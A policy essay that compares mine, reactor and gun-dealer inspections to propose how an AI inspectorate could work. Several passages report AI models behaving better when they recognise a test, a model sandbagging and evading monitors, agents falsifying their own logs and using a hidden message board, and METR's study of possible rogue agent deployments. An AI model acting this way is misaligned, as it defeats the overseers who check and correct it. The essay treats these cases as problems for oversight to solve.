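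The obvious objection is that each country would be giving its companies' secrets to a rival. The article replies that these secrets already leak through job changes, publications, spies and hackers. This is its weakest argument, because a spy gets fragments and may get caught, whereas these inspectors could read nearly everything, including evidence of where a company's safeguards are poor.

A government might also hide a project from the inspectors. The proposed way to detect this is to compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips in declared data centers, and to look for undeclared sites with satellite images and electricity data. If one country refused inspections altogether, the other could turn to export controls or even sabotage, which might slow its rival down but wouldn't verify what it was doing.

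The volume of material would still be an obstacle for American officials inspecting American companies, though espionage by a rival state and a hostile government's secret projects mostly would not. Chiodo told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because they mainly need access to people. Whole-Lab Inspection would let inspectors use AI to search the files, but they could miss a lot that way, as METR's experience at OpenAI shows. A domestic inspectorate could adopt the read-only access and still do most of its work by choosing a few important decisions and questioning the people who made them.

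### Models that recognize a test

The comparison with nuclear, mining and firearms inspections fails mainly because a model may recognize a test and act differently. A valve that passes inspection may still fail the next day, but the inspector's presence doesn't affect how it works.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognize the test and behave well during it. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that safe models always pass, and that dangerous models always pass when they recognize the test but fail 80 percent of the time when they don't. If dangerous models never recognize the test, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. If they recognize it half the time, the chance is about 6 percent. If they always recognize it, the chance is 10 percent, the same as before the test.

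Models can behave differently when they recognize a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that models did more covert harm when researchers reduced the models' awareness of being tested, and less when researchers increased it. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce found that models tended to give more cautious answers to people they took for employees of an AI company. The differences were small on average, but embedded evaluators who use an employee's account may see slightly more cautious behavior than other users do.

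This is harder to detect in the models of 2026. Krywko reports that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person asking, but newer ones no longer do. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's Astra model is much better than the company's GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling what its reasoning shows. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on a test and evade even monitors designed to catch this. Losing readable reasoning would make bad behavior harder to catch. In METR research that Charnock and colleagues cite, monitors caught 52 percent of bad behavior on average without access to an agent's reasoning and 80 percent with it.

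Inspectors have previously faced equipment that behaves well only during tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and reduce their pollution until it was over. Researchers discovered this by measuring cars on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, so investigators could find it and question the people responsible, but an AI model can learn in training to behave well only during tests without any employee intending it.

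Inspectors can do the equivalent of a road test by examining what models do in ordinary work, which is a strong argument for giving them access to a developer's internal logs. Chiodo also favors sampling a model's behavior when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't let anyone anticipate a new problem before it happens. They may also miss behavior that is rare but serious. AI agents, unlike methane leaks or missing rifles, can also falsify records of their own behavior, as the agents at OpenAI had begun to do. Developers should therefore store the logs of what agents do where the agents can't access them, and inspectors should test that separation themselves.

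### What METR's wider review could establish

METR also used Rein's findings in a broader study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire and supplied non-public information. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start one.

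Rein expected a rogue deployment at Anthropic to be fragile at first because someone could easily shut it down. The agents of the time would probably have made a fatal mistake while trying to secure it. He could not establish how many weaknesses remained in the monitoring but suspected at least 5 to 20 basic ones. Charnock and colleagues point out that the public report leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission, so its readers have less information to judge by.

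When a mine inspector finds that the air is safe, the result holds until conditions in the mine change, and the inspector can measure again in minutes. METR's conclusions depended on the limits of the models that companies were using in February and March, but the detailed findings did not come out until May. An AI inspectorate should limit any finding of low risk to the models it examined, and the finding should lapse when the developer starts using a more capable one.

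## Employees as sources of information

Employees know about problems that equipment tests and company records can miss. A methane monitor can pass its test on the day of an inspection even if the foreman tells the crew to ignore it on every other day, and a developer's files can list every safety test it ran without mentioning one that a manager canceled. Employees are unlikely to tell an inspector about such problems if they could lose their jobs for it.

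### Miners

The Mine Act lets miners choose a representative to accompany the inspector and attend the meetings before and after the inspection. MSHA's *A Guide for Miners' Representatives* (2026) explains that two or more miners can choose any person, group or organization. If the representative works at the mine, the operator must keep paying that person during the inspection. MSHA spends 224 hours a year inspecting an average coal mine, so a representative who attended all of them could lose 28 shifts' pay without this rule. If miners have no representative, the inspector must consult a reasonable number of them.

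Some operators have objected to representatives from outside the mine, partly because a union could use its access to recruit members. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), which hears disputes under the Mine Act, has sided with the miners. In *SOL (MSHA) v. Benjamin Coal* (1987), an FMSHRC judge ruled that miners could choose representatives from a union that had no bargaining role at their mine. The company paid a $100 penalty for keeping them out.

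The miners' representative can also demand an immediate inspection by sending MSHA a signed notice of a suspected violation or imminent danger. An individual miner can do this only if the mine has no representative. The U.S. Code requires MSHA to inspect as soon as possible and to give the operator a copy of the notice without the miners' names. If the inspector declines to cite a violation that a representative has reported in writing, the representative can ask for a review and get written reasons, which makes it harder for a lenient inspector to ignore the report.

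The *Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* gives unusually quick help to miners who lose their jobs for complaining about safety. They have 60 days to file a retaliation complaint, and the Labor Department must start investigating within 15 days of receiving it. Unless the department finds the complaint frivolous, it can get an order giving the miner the job back while the case continues. Sometimes the miner and the operator agree that the miner will stay home with pay instead. If the department later finds no retaliation, the miner can still pursue the case alone, and an operator that loses must pay the miner's legal costs.

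Miners at Upper Big Branch had all these rights, but Massey still intimidated people who might have complained.

### Whether worker participation makes mines safer

The best evidence comes from comparing union and nonunion mines, because a union can pick experienced representatives and defend them. *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), by the legal scholar Alison Morantz, compared underground coal mines between 1993 and 2010. After adjusting for differences such as mine size, she found that union mines had about a seventh to a third fewer traumatic injuries and about 30 to 80 percent fewer deaths. Earlier research on the 1970s and 1980s found no such benefit.

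Morantz focused on deaths and traumatic injuries because they are hard to hide. Union mines reported more injuries in total, which suggests that their miners were more willing to report minor ones. An inspectorate that judged mines by total reported injuries would therefore have penalized mines for more complete reporting.

The study can't show how much of the difference came from having miners' representatives accompany inspectors. Unions also negotiate over training and staffing, and union mines may differ from nonunion ones in ways the data didn't capture. David Weil's *Enforcing OSHA* (1991) provides more direct evidence about inspections, though in factories. It found that OSHA inspected union factories more often and more closely than nonunion ones, and that union factories paid higher penalties.

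### Reactor workers

Resident inspectors see the same workers every day, and NRC rules let any worker speak to them privately. Workers can also contact the agency through its allegations program, which handles claims of wrongdoing or poor safety that the NRC hasn't yet verified. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* counts 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. They covered reactors, other licensees and suppliers, and a few came from companies reporting their own staff. The NRC confirmed 18 percent of the reactor allegations it closed in 2024. The rest weren't necessarily false, because some complaints are too vague to check.

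At the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, allegations from people on site rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024. Inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that the interviewees felt free to raise concerns. But a separate team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that most operators wouldn't take a nuclear safety concern to their managers, because the behavior of senior managers had discouraged them. The first interviews couldn't have revealed this because they didn't include anyone from operations.

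A rise in allegations doesn't always mean that workers are afraid. Allegations also rose at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, from three to 11, but inspectors spoke with 179 people there and found that staff were comfortable raising concerns. A fall could mean that managers have improved or that workers have given up on reporting problems. NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists only three allegations about Saint Lucie in 2025, and interviews with 29 people that March found no new problems, which supports the first explanation. The NRC does many of these interviews during its team inspections of how plants find and fix problems, and it cut back those inspections in 2026.

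NRC rules forbid plant owners and their contractors from punishing workers for raising safety concerns. The rules also ban employment agreements and legal settlements that would discourage a worker from talking to the agency. The NRC can fine a company that retaliates, but a fired worker who wants the job back must go to the Labor Department, and normally has to show first that the complaint has merit.

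Retaliation was the most common subject of allegations in 2024. Only 41 percent of retaliation complaints at reactors included enough facts to justify looking further, and by the end of April 2025 the NRC hadn't confirmed any from 2024. Most of those that warranted investigation were still open, since an investigation can take a year. Among complaints that had enough facts and were closed, 83 percent ended because the worker withdrew. The NRC also offers mediation, and about half of mediated cases have historically settled. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) reports that the agency investigated more retaliation cases in fiscal 2025 than the year before, but far fewer than before the pandemic.

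### Gun shop employees

A gun shop clerk has much less protection. The Gun Control Act doesn't let employees send a representative with the ATF investigator or demand an inspection, and it has no procedure for fired employees to get their jobs back. Federal law makes it a crime to retaliate against anyone who truthfully reports a federal crime to law enforcement, but only prosecutors can enforce it. Otherwise, the clerk depends on state law. California, for example, protects employees in every industry who report a violation to the government, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

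A clerk's tip can help ATF get a warrant for an extra inspection, but a small shop has so few employees that the owner could probably guess who had talked. ATF needs tips less than nuclear and mining inspectors do because a missing rifle shows up in an inventory count. An AI inspectorate would need employees' help much more than ATF does, since a canceled test may leave no trace.

### What the law protects at AI companies

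Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter to OpenAI in which 20 House Democrats cite The New York Times. OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the attack more than 30 hours in advance. The employees had no inspectorate to contact, whereas miners whose managers gave them the same answer could have requested an inspection.

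California's SB 53 protects some employees who take such warnings to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and certain colleagues within the company, according to the text on FindLaw. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and show the reports to its directors every quarter. If a fired employee shows that the report contributed to the firing, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. A court can order temporary relief when there is reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the law. This resembles the miners' quick reinstatement, except that the employee has to bring the case.

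The law leaves large gaps. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", as defined in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, have the right to report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. LawAI notes that it is unclear whether this covers only a few safety specialists or also everyone who works on security. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who sees that a test is badly monitored can hardly calculate whether the risk meets that threshold.

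Any employee of a developer has legal protection for reporting a violation of SB 53, which includes the company's failure to follow its published safety framework. For example, an employee could report that the company didn't monitor models during testing as it had promised in the framework. Contractors, who often do safety testing, and outside evaluators don't have this protection. The state can fine a developer only $10,000 for retaliating.

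### Contracts, shares and the OpenAI firings

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the company backed down after press coverage. The amount at risk was almost 200 times California's maximum fine for retaliation, so restoring a fired employee's salary would be a poor remedy unless the shares were restored too. SB 53 bans contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects, but the NRC's ban is broader because it covers agreements that merely discourage workers from speaking.

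In fall 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Its stated reason was that they had mishandled sensitive information, not that they had raised safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with a researcher then at Redwood Research. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that Korbak had been a contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, and that Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety groups.

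The public can't tell from these accounts who is right. But even if OpenAI had good reasons, the firings could make other employees cautious with embedded evaluators, whose interviews depend on staff speaking freely. SB 53 wouldn't protect a disclosure to a private evaluator, because the law doesn't list private evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures.

Federal proposals would close some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues say it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one had broken a law. That standard is much easier to meet than California's threshold of 50 casualties. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and double the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill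 was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons of Delaware proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment would also cover contractors. A third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would turn the states' rules against retaliation into a national standard, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

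| | Mines | Reactors | Gun dealers | AI developers in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees can send someone with the inspector** | Yes, with pay for one | Yes, without a Mine Act-style pay guarantee | No | No inspections |
| **Employees can ask for an inspection** | Yes, and MSHA must come | Yes, but the NRC decides | Only by a tip | Only by a report to officials |
| **Job back before the case ends** | Yes, unless the complaint is frivolous | Only after an early finding of merit | Depends on the state | If a court orders it |

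### The letter of July 2026

On July 28, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures that day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories are asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

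The letter shows that many employees want the government involved, but it is weak evidence that they would report their own employers. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and AI Frontiers notes that both companies endorsed its message, so their employees risked little by signing. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 employees of the two companies signed another letter, which urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI. That was riskier, but still easier than telling an inspector about a particular violation, because a whistleblower usually acts alone and may have to reveal company secrets.

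### An accompaniment right for AI employees

At a frontier developer, an employee representative would sit beside the inspector while managers demonstrated a system, such as the one that monitors internal agents. If the managers left out a group of agents, the representative could point that out, whereas an outside inspector might take months to learn enough to notice the omission.

The Mine Act lets any two workers choose a representative. That rule would work badly at a company with thousands of employees, because many pairs could each choose someone different. A secret ballot among technical staff and long-term contractors would be better. Managers shouldn't vote or be eligible for the role. Like an escort, the representative should already have access to the systems under inspection, so that no union, activist group or competitor could use the role to see the company's secrets. Staff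 could still bring an outside adviser to meetings where no secrets would be revealed.

A representative might pass on what colleagues told the inspector, or use inspections to obstruct a rival team's project. The inspector should therefore interview employees without the representative present and decide alone what to examine. The company should have to pay the representative's normal salary for time spent on inspections and let their shares keep vesting, because shares make up much of what AI employees earn.

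### A right to request an inspection

Every employee, contractor and outside evaluator should have the right to request an inspection, even where staff have a representative. A request would name the system and the suspected violation or danger. The inspectorate would have to respond within a few days and, if it decided not to inspect, explain why in writing. Grassley's standard of a "substantial and specific" danger would be reasonable until Congress sets detailed safety rules.

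Keeping the name of an employee who complains secret from the company would be hard. The NRC doesn't publish allegation counts for most small licensees, partly because an employer with few workers could guess who had complained. An AI safety team may be just as small, and the company's computers record who opened each file, so removing the name from the complaint, as MSHA does, wouldn't be enough. Inspectors should write their own summary for the company and ask for a wider set of files than the complaint mentions. If the matter can wait, they could also raise it during a routine visit.

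The number of requests would probably be manageable. In 2024, the median reactor site had three allegations from people on site. If a plant has about 900 workers, a developer with 5,000 would have about 17 allegations a year at the same rate, and inspectors would confirm about three of them at the NRC's 2024 rate. AI employees might complain more often, because they disagree about which risks are serious and have fewer settled rules.

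Some employees might request inspections to delay a product they dislike, settle a grudge or protect themselves from being fired for poor work. A request alone shouldn't stop any work, and the law should punish deliberate lies but not honest mistakes. Quick reinstatement of fired employees is harder to copy from mining, because an AI company may believe that the employee leaked its secrets. The company could pay the employee to stay home, as some mine operators do, and keep their shares vesting while suspending their access to code and weights.

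These rights help only with problems that people notice. Miners work beside the hazard, but much of the activity at an AI company now happens among agents that no employee is watching. OpenAI's agents, for example, used an improvised message board. Employees can't report a board like that if nobody at the company knows it exists, but they can report that nobody is checking for one.

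## From a finding to a penalty or a shutdown

Once an inspector finds a problem, someone has to decide how serious it is and what the business must do. The NRC grades reactor problems by how much they raise the risk of an accident, and does more inspections at plants with serious problems. MSHA inspectors set a deadline for each repair and can order people out of a mine on the spot. ATF has few options between warning gun dealers and taking away their license.

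### The colors of a reactor finding

Suppose a resident inspector discovers that an emergency pump wouldn't have started because a mechanic had miswired its switch. The NRC asks whether the plant failed to meet a requirement or standard, and whether it could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the problem. If both are true, the NRC calls the mistake a "performance deficiency". A deficiency that is more than minor becomes an official finding, and the NRC assigns it a color through its significance determination process.

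For most equipment, the color depends on how much the deficiency raised the yearly chance of reactor core damage above the plant's normal level. The table shows the response to a single finding of each color, according to the manual the NRC revised in May 2026.

| Color | Added chance of core damage per reactor-year | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Leaves the repair to the plant and continues normal inspections |
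| **White** | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Inspects how the plant explained and fixed the problem |
| **Yellow** | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Also checks for itself how far the problem extends |
| **Red** | More than 1 in 10,000 | Inspects the plant broadly, including its safety culture, and expects its managers to meet the commissioners |

Suppose the yearly risk of core damage is 1 in 100,000 with the pump working and 7 in 100,000 without it. If the pump was out of order for a month, the outage added a twelfth of the difference, or 5 in a million, and the finding is white. If nobody noticed for six months, the outage added 3 in 100,000, and the same wiring mistake is yellow. For faults that could lead to a large early release of radiation, the NRC sets each limit ten times lower.

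The colors date from 2000, when they replaced a grading system that, according to the NRC, many people considered "highly subjective". The NRC uses them to sort plants into the five columns of a chart called the Action Matrix. Plants in the first column get only the baseline inspections, and a plant in the fifth is not allowed to operate. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 90 of 95 reactors were in the first column for 2025 and the other five in the second.

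The NRC's commissioners loosened the matrix in January 2026. Three white findings in the same broad area used to put a plant in the third column, as one yellow finding does, but white findings no longer add up this way. White findings that a plant discovers itself no longer move it out of the first column, though inspectors still review the repair.

The rule on self-discovered problems gives plants a good reason to look for them. The other change is harder to defend. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, Crowell voted against it because several white findings together can be a sign of decline. No plant had reached the third column that way since 2015, which he thought might mean the old rule was working. Failing to connect separate warnings was also one of the NRC's mistakes at Davis-Besse.

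In May 2026, the NRC also changed how inspectors separate minor deficiencies from green findings. In the examples in Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a deficiency is now minor if the safety system could still do its job without repairs or other special measures, and green if it needed them. A review board at headquarters helps settle disagreements among NRC staff. This should make decisions more consistent between regions, and plants must still correct minor violations. But the NRC expects to record fewer green findings, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates*, so a drop after the change won't prove that plants have become safer.

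The NRC seldom fines a plant for an ordinary finding. It mostly reserves fines for deliberate violations, false information and violations that cause actual harm. Many shutdowns require no decision by the NRC, because each reactor's license sets the conditions under which it must shut down. Under typical terms, a plant that loses one of its emergency diesel generators has 72 hours to repair it. If it can't, it must stop the nuclear reaction within the next six hours and cool the reactor down within the next 36.

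The NRC can also order a shutdown. In 1987, it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

### Citations and withdrawal orders in mines

A mine inspector who finds coal dust piled under a conveyor belt writes a citation with a deadline, perhaps the end of the shift. If the dust is still there at the deadline and the inspector sees no reason to allow more time, the inspector orders everyone out of the affected area except those needed for the cleanup.

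The inspector also decides whether the violation is "significant and substantial". The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which is independent of MSHA, has developed a test for this. The violation must contribute to a definite hazard, the hazard must be reasonably likely to injure someone, and the injury must be reasonably likely to be serious. Dust beside an overheated roller would probably qualify, but the same dust might not if it were soaking wet and far from any ignition source.

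A careless operator faces faster action. If the mine's own examiner had recorded the dust for three shifts and managers had ignored it, the inspector can call this an "unwarrantable failure" to comply. If the violation was also significant and substantial, another unwarrantable failure found within 90 days brings an immediate withdrawal order. MSHA can also declare a pattern of serious violations at a mine. From then until a complete inspection finds no significant and substantial violations, each new one closes the affected area.

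A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the operator to clear the area at once, even if the operator has broken no rule. The Mine Act defines an imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm before anyone can correct it. The operator can appeal to the Review Commission, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

MSHA calculates most fines from a published table that assigns points for the mine's size and record, the operator's negligence, and how many people the violation could have hurt and how badly. MSHA issued 87,372 citations and orders in fiscal 2025, about seven per mine, and marked 18 percent as significant and substantial. It assessed $62.4 million in penalties, or about $714 per citation or order, before any reductions on appeal.

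The average fine for coal mines was $831. The average coal mine produces about 1,600 tons a day, worth roughly $80,000 at $50 a ton, so losing a day's production would cost it far more than a typical fine.

### Warnings and revocations for gun dealers

Suppose an ATF investigator finds that a shop has no record of what happened to several guns. The investigator first lists the violations in a report. ATF's *Federal Firearms Administrative Action Policy and Procedures* (2025) describes what can follow. A warning letter is enough for many paperwork problems, such as recording a certain share of sales late. For unexplained missing guns, ATF usually holds a warning conference, where the dealer presents a written plan for obeying the law. If the gaps are extensive and willful, ATF generally recommends revoking the license.

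ATF doesn't have to use these responses in order, and it can revoke a license after one inspection. But it must prove that the dealer acted willfully, which ATF defines as showing purposeful disregard of, plain indifference to, or reckless disregard of a known legal duty. Evidence can include earlier warnings, a signed statement that the dealer had received the rules, or the dealer's own admissions. ATF can impose fines or suspensions only for certain violations of the rules on background checks and child-safety locks. For most other violations, it has to choose between a warning and closing the business.

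According to ATF's *Revocation of Firearms Licenses*, a dealer has 15 days after receiving a revocation notice to request a hearing. The regional official who issued the notice also decides the case after the hearing. The dealer then has 60 days to go to federal court, but must stop selling guns during the appeal unless ATF or the court allows otherwise. ATF's internal deadlines allow about seven months between the end of an inspection and the decision, not counting the time needed to prepare a transcript.

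### Zero tolerance and its repeal

In June 2021, the Biden administration told ATF to revoke the license of any dealer who willfully committed one of five violations: selling to someone barred from having a gun, skipping a background check, falsifying records, ignoring a trace request or refusing an inspection. ATF's director could still make exceptions in extraordinary circumstances. Feldman, who worked on the policy as an adviser to Biden, explains in *What Just Happened* that ATF had too often let dealers off with warnings for such violations.

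ProPublica reported that revocations, which numbered fewer than 50 in each year from 2019 to 2021, rose to 181 in 2023. In fiscal 2024 they reached 195, the most in at least two decades. According to The Trace (2025), ATF softened the policy in August 2024 by clarifying that an accidental paperwork error might not be willful even if the dealer knew the rule. The Trump administration announced the policy's repeal in April 2025 and issued a replacement in May.

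ATF revoked 56 licenses in calendar 2025, down from 183 the year before, according to records it released to USA Today (*ATF stripped licenses from fewer gun shops in 2025*). ATF's figure of 83 is for fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024, when zero tolerance was still in force. The policy change resembles an experiment in how much discretion to give inspectors, because the gun laws stayed the same. The table compares ATF's results for fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, leaving out a few smaller categories.

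| Result of inspection | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **No violations** | 5,207 (53.7%) | 4,604 (54.3%) |
| **Report of violations only** | 1,689 (17.4%) | 1,553 (18.3%) |
| **Warning letter** | 721 (7.4%) | 677 (8.0%) |
| **Warning conference** | 214 (2.2%) | 547 (6.5%) |
| **Revocation** | 195 (2.0%) | 83 (1.0%) |
| **License surrendered or business closed** | 1,488 (15.3%) | 881 (10.4%) |

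The share of inspections that found no violations hardly changed, but revocations fell by half as a share of inspections, while warning conferences nearly tripled. This suggests that ATF became more lenient, not that dealers became more law-abiding. The comparison is imperfect because ATF made fewer inspections in 2025 and may have chosen different dealers.

The industry's main complaint was that ATF closed shops for clerical mistakes. Lawrence Keane of the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the industry's trade association, also argues in *ATF 'Zero-Tolerance' Report Shows Imperative of Trump's Decision to Ditch Policy* (The Outdoor Wire, 2025) that surrendered licenses show the real harm. He says they rose from 80 in 2023 to more than 1,480 in 2024. But the 2024 figure includes businesses that had simply closed, and the same category still contained 881 dealers in fiscal 2025.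 The increase may partly reflect a change in what ATF counted.

Independent evidence partly supports the industry. The Trace (2024) reviewed records of 91 revocations from 2021 and 2022 and found that most involved serious violations, such as gun trafficking or repeated sales to people barred from having guns. In about 20 percent of cases, though, supervisors overruled investigators who had recommended a warning. A shop in Cheyenne, Wyoming, lost its license after its first inspection because ATF couldn't find proof of one background check. The owner said he later found the document in the records ATF returned to him, but ATF wouldn't reverse its decision.

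Gun-control groups say the repeal helps dangerous dealers. Smoking Gun, a website run by Everytown, points out that inspectors had found repeat violations at about two-thirds of the revoked dealers whose reports ATF published. ATF has since invited dealers who lost their licenses under the policy to reapply. One Arizona shop lost its license after four inspections in five years, and a federal judge found that it had "purposefully disregarded" the rules. ProPublica reports that in July 2025 ATF gave a license to a business belonging to one of the shop's co-owners.

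Neither side can yet show how the policy affected crime. Murders fell while zero tolerance was in force, but they fell again in 2025. Trafficked guns can take about three years to turn up at crime scenes, so any effect of the repeal may come later.

Even a strict national rule didn't produce uniform results. The Trace found that in 2024, ATF revoked 0.4 percent of the licenses it inspected in its Houston division and more than 13 percent in its Washington division. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the dealers. Strictness can also reduce the information an agency receives. Daryl McCormick, a retired ATF official, told ProPublica that dealers who are on bad terms with ATF are less likely to report suspicious buyers.

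An AI inspectorate should be able to impose fines and limited restrictions, so that it doesn't have to choose between sending a warning letter and closing a company. Congress should also write the presumed penalty for the worst violations into law. Otherwise, a new administration could abandon the penalty while leaving the safety rules unchanged, as happened with firearms.

### What an AI inspector would measure against

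All three agencies compare what they find with written rules, such as methane limits in mines. No binding federal rule sets how safe a frontier developer's models must be. Developers publish their own safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them.

An inspector could check whether a company followed its framework, but not whether the framework was good enough. A typical threshold might require extra safeguards once a model could "significantly" help a beginner make a biological weapon. Two competent testers could disagree about what counts as significant. They could also get different results from the same model, because a model that fails with simple instructions may succeed with better tools, more attempts or more computing time.

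AI also has no equivalent of the NRC's risk figures. Engineers can estimate the risk from a broken pump because they have decades of data on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. There is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI, and developers replace their models every few months. Even the size of a training run is only a rough guide, since better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing power.

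Even the NRC doesn't base every color rating on a calculated probability. It has used fixed criteria for security findings, because nobody can calculate how often terrorists will attack a plant. AI misuse is hard to predict for the same reason: it depends on what people decide to do. An AI inspectorate would do better to adopt fixed criteria than to wait for a reliable probability or make one up.

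The test for significant and substantial violations in mines would be a useful starting point. Suppose a company's monitoring of its AI agents fails for a weekend, violating its framework. The inspector would ask whether the failure contributed to a definite hazard, whether harm was reasonably likely and whether that harm would be serious. If the agents were sorting documents without internet access, the violation would be minor. If they had hacking tools and a possible route to the internet, the violation would be serious even if nothing happened that weekend. Inspectors would still need judgment, but published appeal decisions could make the answers more predictable over time.

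### Holding developers to their own frameworks

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a way to turn the frameworks into enforceable rules. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover any developer that has begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer's framework would have to cover five subjects:

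- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- hacking;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

For each, the developer would explain its tests, the results that would trigger safeguards, and when it would notify the government. Federal minimum standards would stop companies from setting their thresholds so high that no model would reach them. Government examiners would check both whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework met the standards. ARI would let accredited private examiners help with the first check but never the second. Updates could make the standards stricter but couldn't reduce the public's margin of safety.

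ARI illustrates the plan with a fictional company, Unicorn AI. Unicorn tells the government 45 days before it intends to start using a new model internally. Federal testers have 30 days to examine a version without its safety training, using their own tools and tests that Unicorn has never seen. Unicorn's tests had put the model just below its threshold for hacking ability. The federal testers draw out more of that ability and conclude that the model has crossed the threshold.

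Unicorn thinks its existing safeguards are sufficient, but the testers disagree. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond. It offers to test the model more thoroughly, repeat its own evaluation and add safeguards. Under its own framework, it can't use the model internally in the meantime. The dispute ends within a few weeks, and the regulator later makes the more demanding test method a minimum standard for every developer.

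This works like a reactor license, which sets in advance the conditions under which the plant must shut down. The company can't complain that officials made up the rule after seeing the model, and officials don't need to prove an emergency. Under self-regulation, a developer that tests less thoroughly would face fewer restrictions, and the outside test corrects this.

In the story, Unicorn gives in, but a real company might argue that the federal testers had given the model help that no attacker would have. ARI's blueprint says that when a company and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment should stop until they settle the dispute. Neither document sets a deadline for settling it, so a regulator could keep a model off the market for months without using its emergency powers or going to court. The law should give an independent panel a fixed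 period, perhaps 30 days, to rule on a disputed test, and let either side appeal.

The Unicorn dispute also never becomes public. Secrecy makes sense for details that would help hackers, but the NRC publishes the color ratings of most of its findings. An AI inspectorate could likewise announce that a model had crossed a threshold without explaining how.

### Who should be able to stop a model

The government had no such framework in June 2026, when export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). ARI writes that the administration now regularly uses "unspecified criteria" to prevent releases.

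Officials may have had good reasons to act, but they published no criteria, so other developers couldn't tell what would make their own models acceptable, and the public couldn't judge whether the danger had passed by July 1. A mine operator under a withdrawal order, by contrast, knows which area is closed and what repair will reopen it. A quick appeal is also difficult because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions.

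Under ARI, only senior officials named in the law could issue emergency orders. An order could halt training, internal use or a release, or recall a model already in use. It would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant the extension, and the order would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period.

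| | Reactors | Mines | Gun dealers | ARI's plan for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can order an immediate stop** | Senior NRC officials | Any MSHA inspector | Nobody; revocation takes months | Senior officials named in the law |
| **Who reviews it first** | NRC judges | Independent commission | The ATF official who issued the notice | A court |
| **Effect during the appeal** | Stop continues unless the judges lift it | Imminent-danger order continues | Shop stays closed unless ATF or a court allows sales | Stop continues for a limited time |

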